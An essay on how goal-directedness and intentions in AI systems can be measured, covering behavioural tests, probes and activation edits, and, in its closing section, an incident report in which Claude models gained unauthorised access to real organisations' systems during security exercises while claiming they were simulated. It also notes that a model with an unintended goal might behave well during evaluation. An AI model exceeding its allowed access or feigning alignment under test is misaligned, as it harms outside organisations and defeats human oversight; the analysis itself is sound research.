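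An experiment in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* shows that this is a practical problem. MacDermott and colleagues scored the best possible policies in a small grid as they varied the number of goal squares. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 natural units with one goal square to 18.9 with four, because it became easier to reach a goal square by luck. But when a program searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour also fitted the goal of reaching only those. The measure therefore gave this narrower goal a higher score than the goal the researchers had set.

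We could test for the narrower goal by blocking the nearest squares. A policy with that goal would have nowhere to go, while a policy whose goal was to reach any goal square would head for another. We can test the mouse's goal in the same way, by replacing the cheese with bread or by making the mouse wait. No series of tests will settle every detail of a goal, but there may not always be a fact to settle. Someone who wants a glass of water may have no preference about the shape of the glass. If a goal is partly indefinite, a correct description of it will be indefinite in the same way.

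Another difficulty arises when there are several agents. Suppose that two mice compete for the same cheese and can see each other move. Each mouse's best choice depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. A mouse that turns away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Methods exist for finding the best strategies in such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Cano Córdoba and colleagues avoid this problem by treating everyone except the car as part of the environment. That is reasonable if their model gives the right probabilities for what the pedestrian will do, but it would not suit a pedestrian who was trying to outguess the car.

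Another problem is that agents with the same goal can be hard to tell apart. When Kenton and colleagues applied their method to a human and a robot that shared a utility function, it wrongly treated them as one agent.

These are good reasons to doubt that today's formulas will work outside small examples, but weaker reasons to doubt that there is anything to measure. A chess position can have a best move even if no computer will ever find it. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves write that a failure to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

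Their deeper argument starts from Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal whenever doing so helps us predict behaviour. If so, two people with different purposes could be justified in attributing different goals to the same system, and we couldn't claim that a measure based on this idea had found the one goal the system really has. This is right, but a measurement can depend on our choices and still be objective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 miles an hour relative to the ground, and neither figure is a matter of opinion. Similarly, once two researchers have agreed on a utility function, a set of decisions and a range of situations, they will calculate the same score for the same mouse. They may disagree about which utility functions to try, but they can settle many such disagreements by seeing whose predictions are accurate in new situations.

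Rajcic and Søgaard recommend that researchers keep using these measures, but only in suitable settings, and study how goal-directed behaviour arises by running realistic simulations of many agents together. This would avoid some of the artificial assumptions of the mouse examples, but simulations are useful only if systems behave in them as they would elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with an unintended goal might behave as its makers wish when that helps it achieve its own goal. If it did so throughout the simulation, nobody could tell from its behaviour there whether it had the intended goal.

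## Looking for represented goals inside AI systems

Two AI systems that behave alike in every test might still differ internally. On the intention account, a person walks to the kitchen because of a present state of mind that is about a drink. An AI system would have something similar if it contained a state that represented a future outcome and steered its behaviour towards that outcome. Fred Adams similarly required a goal-directed system to represent its goal.

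Such states are easier to look for in a neural network than in a brain. A network's weights stay the same after training, but it computes new numbers, its *activations*, from each input. Researchers can record every activation and change any of them. To find out what information the activations contain, they often train a *probe*, a simple program, to predict some fact, such as the network's next move, from the activations alone.

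A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. We can read how far a car has gone from the mileage on its dashboard, but altering the figure would not move the car. So we also need to know whether changing the inner state changes the behaviour.

### A formal definition of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, start from the idea that someone who acts to bring about an outcome would have no reason to act if that outcome were guaranteed anyway. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose that the garage is worth £4,000 to Bob, the insurance pays £10,000, and he does not care about the car. Burning the garage makes him £6,000 better off than leaving it alone.

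- If Bob were certain to get the £10,000 anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth £10,000 to him, which is more than £6,000. So he intends to get the payout.
- If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth nothing to him. So he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows that he will.

In general, an agent that follows policy π intends an outcome *O* if there is another policy π̂ that it could have followed, a set of outcomes *Y* that includes *O*, and a set of circumstances *W*, such that

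E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with *Y* fixed in *W* as it would be under π].

Here E[U] is the utility the agent expects. *Y* and *W* must also be as small as possible, or we could add the car to the payout and count both as intended. *W* excludes luck. If a user falls asleep with a video app running, the app does not intend the user to keep "watching", because that would have happened whatever it recommended.

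We calculate both sides from the agent's own beliefs and values, so the outcome never has to happen. The person who walks to the dry tap intends to get a drink, because they believe the walk will lead to one. But the definition only compares choices and does not specify how a choice has to produce a movement, so it does not solve the problem that the example of the nervous climber raised for the causal theory of action.

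This definition is hard to apply to a neural network because we can't simply look up its beliefs and values. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version based on whether the system acts differently once we guarantee the outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that acts optimally in every altered situation and changes its policy only when doing so is strictly better.

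They tried this version on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This suggests that the first answer was meant to get the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". The model stopped trying if the user had already said "banana", but not if the user had said "apple".

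A third test went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make" it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user about explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may instead not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named one, or that the extra sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. We cannot tell from the answers alone which explanation is right, which is a reason to look inside the model.

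### A probe without an edit

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness in a model's activations. They assumed that a system rewarded in only a few situations has to look further ahead than one rewarded all the time, and so is more goal-directed. To imitate this difference in a language model, they trained copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word), and others from a single token chosen at random.

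A classifier then learned to tell the two kinds of copy apart by their activations. It also worked on copies trained on different maths problems, and it placed copies that had learned from ten words between the two kinds. So this kind of training leaves a detectable trace in the activations.

The trace probably has little to do with goals. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the method simply equates sparse training with goal-directedness, and a model that learns from one random word per problem has no obvious need to look ahead. In addition, Xu and Rivera read the activations without editing them, so their experiment does not show whether the trace affects what the model does.

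### Moving the cheese inside the network

An edit did change the behaviour of one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with cheese in the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that when the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese. In 5,000 mazes where the routes to the corner and the cheese diverged, three distance measurements predicted the agent's choice 82.4 per cent of the time, whereas always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. The agent seemed to have two goals, and how near the cheese looked helped to determine which it pursued.

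About halfway through the network, 32,768 activations form 128 grids, each laid out like a rough map of the maze. In 11 of these grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these 11 grids with the corresponding grids from another maze. The agent's preferred move where the routes split changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

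They then set a single activation to a high value, and the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They could not send it to every location, and the edit worked less well far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

The grids that Mini and colleagues call representations of a goal stand for where the cheese is now, not for a future in which the agent has reached it. If we tricked a hungry person into seeing a sandwich on the wrong table, they would walk to that table. We would have changed their belief about where the sandwich was, but not their desire for it. The edits to the maze network may have done the same.

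### Plans in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for states about the future in an agent that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so thinking ahead helps. The agent had no separate, built-in model for predicting the effects of its moves.

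For each square of the grid, probes predicted from the activations whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether it would push a box off the square, and which way. Both kinds did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew from both ends, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before starting, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if the agent was using the time to improve its plan.

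To test whether the agent relied on these plans, the researchers built levels that it could solve by a short route, which it normally took, or a long one. They edited the activations in the agent's three-layer network, one layer at a time. They added the pattern that a probe had learned to associate with never using the squares on the short route, and the pattern for setting off along the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random patterns of similar size.

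| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | Agent pushes a box along the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (random pattern: 33.7%) | 56.2% (random pattern: 31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (random pattern: 29.8%) | 72.7% (random pattern: 30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (random pattern: 27.8%) | 80.6% (random pattern: 4.1%) |

Changing the inner state usually changed the behaviour. Marking the short route as unused may have made the agent treat it as blocked, but the researchers specified only the start of the long route, and the agent found the rest itself.

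These inner states are much like intentions as Bratman described them, since they are plans that guide later steps. They also don't depend on success. The agent formed plans even in levels from which the researchers had removed the player, so nobody could carry them out.

However, the edits changed only how the agent solved the puzzle. It still put the boxes on the targets. Bush and colleagues did not find a separate state that makes this the agent's aim, and there may not be one. The aim could be built into the way the agent searches for plans, just as the steady speed of an engine with Watt's governor depends on the whole mechanism rather than on a part that represents the speed.

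### Choosing the rhyme first

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, but at least one has shown signs of planning ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers found that internal features associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

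They then edited these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". When they inserted a different word in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time, and the rest of the line usually led up to it sensibly. Editing the same features at other points in the text had no effect on the rhyme.

Here a present state represents a word the model has not yet written, and changing that state changes both the final word and the words leading up to it. The earlier words depend on this state rather than on the final word itself. If someone switched the model off halfway through the line, the feature would still have been steering it towards a rhyme, even though the model never reached it. But the researchers found features of this kind in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because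 their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

Later work suggests that such planning is inconsistent. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* (2025) uses a strict standard, under which a model plans a word only if it has a representation that helps to cause both the word and the earlier text that prepares for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For instance, a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a", and removing the feature changes what they write. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

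In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui compared models of more than ten sizes from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In all three families, a probe at the end of the first line could predict the coming rhyme, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when they swapped activations between runs, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information, while the other models encoded it without using it.

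*What's the plan?* (2026) seems to point the other way. It reports that adding a suitable pattern to the activations could change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models. The two results may be compatible, because a model might follow a plan that researchers insert even if it doesn't normally form one at that point. If so, an edit shows that a state *can* steer the model, but we also need evidence that the model's own state does so when nobody interferes.

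### Stated aims and actual behaviour

A much simpler method, which sometimes works, is to ask the model what it is trying to do, or to read the reasoning that many models write before they act. In a variation on the "banana" test, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and it moved on to "banana" once the user had.

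But a model's account of itself can also be wrong. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. Its activations showed that it had instead used one set of features to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the last digit. The model had learned to explain addition from texts written by people, but had learned to add in some other way.

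Written reasoning can still be useful despite mistakes like this. When a model needs to work through a problem in writing, the text helps cause its answer, and researchers can edit the text to see whether the answer changes.

### Does an intention have to be conscious?

If only conscious beings can intend things, none of these experiments can show that an AI system has intentions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the same issue for desires in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). Their main examples are *language agents*, which combine a language model with files that record the agent's observations, goals and plans. In one experiment, a group of these agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's file gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in its plans.

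Whether the agent wanted to hold a party depends on what a desire is. On what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a *narrow* dispositional account, wanting a party means being disposed to act in ways that would bring one about if your beliefs were true. The agent seems to meet this condition. A *wide* dispositional account adds dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as pleasure when it looks as though the party will happen. If the agent cannot feel anything, it has at most a borderline desire on this account. On a representational account, wanting a party means having an inner representation of one that plays the right part in causing what you do. The agent's file contains a sentence about the party, and the program uses that sentence to make the agent's plans.

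So only the wide account requires consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons to doubt that account. A person could be moved by duty without taking any pleasure in it, and if intelligent aliens arrived on Earth, we could probably discover what they wanted before we knew whether they were conscious. These are good reasons if we want desires to explain behaviour. The sleeper who still intends to catch a morning train seems to be a third, although a defender of the wide account can reply that the sleeper is still disposed to have the right experiences on waking.

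The representational account has a different weakness. A sentence in a file gets its meaning from how English speakers use it, much as the number on a thermostat's dial means something to the people who set it. If the agent responded to the word "party" by arranging a funeral, we would say that its goal was to hold a funeral, whatever was in the file. So even here, we rely on the agent's dispositions to find out what the representation stands for.

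Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, leave consciousness out altogether. They propose to measure "functional intentionality", by which they mean behaviour of the kind that courts and philosophers treat as a sign of intent. An evaluator would give a system from 0 to 4 points for each of five qualities:

- purpose, or sticking to a stable objective;
- foresight about consequences;
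- volition, or starting things without a prompt;
- commitment over time, even after interruptions;
- coherence between means and ends.

The average determines a level from 0 to 4, and systems at higher levels would need closer supervision. For example, Chiappetta and Mahari suggest a system that drafts and revises contracts with little oversight might average 3.0, which puts it at level 3. A lawyer should then have to approve its important clauses.

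The proposal is a sensible way to decide how much supervision a system needs, but it has not yet been tested. Oddly for a measure of intention, it would place a system with no stable objective at level 3 if the system scored 0 on purpose and 4 on everything else, for an average of 3.2. The score measures how far a system behaves as if it had intentions, but not what it intends.

### Models that acted on real systems

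A recent case shows how much can depend on what a system intends. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in security exercises in which each had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a mistake in the set-up.

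The models differed in what they wrote about their situation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated. Yet when researchers showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

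The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with changes. At one point, when they strengthened the signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the stronger signs. It abandoned its original approach in every replay only when the text in front of it stated outright that a system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

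A future success cannot have caused Mythos 5's behaviour, because time ran out while the model was still trying. Under field theory, the open network connection would explain the behaviour, but it affected where the model could go, not what it was looking for. If a system's goal is whatever its designers intend, the goal was to solve the exercise within its limits, and the model failed.

The selection-history account explains the model's persistence by what training rewarded. If training rewarded the model for completing tasks, its persistence was for completing tasks, even in a situation that training never included. But the history does not explain everything. Anthropic found examples of similarly biased reasoning during training, but they did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause.

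On a disposition account, we identify a system's goal by looking at what stays the same in its behaviour when circumstances change. Mythos 5 kept working towards a solution when one approach failed and when evidence mounted that the systems were real, but it mostly stopped once it could no longer doubt that they were. So its goal was to solve the exercise, and harming real organisations was a risk it was willing to take rather than something it aimed at. Similarly, a driver who overtakes on a blind bend risks a crash to get home sooner.

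The goal may have been broader than finding the hidden information. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model lost contact with its assigned target and moved on to other systems. When researchers replayed the incident and told the model it could end the task without penalty if something in the set-up had failed, it gave up every time, within four turns of losing its target. This suggests that it was trying to bring the task to an acceptable end, whether or not it found the information, although the new instructions may have changed its goal.

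What Mythos 5 itself intended depends on what it believed. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who sets out to kill his uncle and, on the way, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was. If Mythos 5 really believed that everything was simulated, it intended only to enter simulated systems, but if it suspected the truth, it intended to enter systems that it knew might be real.

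Mythos 5's activations provide a little evidence for the second possibility. In 44 of the 234 steps in which the model referred to a simulation, a tool that translates activations into ordinary language produced a description of the situation as real. But such tools can produce false descriptions, and this one only reads activations without changing them, so it cannot show that a hidden belief guided the model's actions. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.
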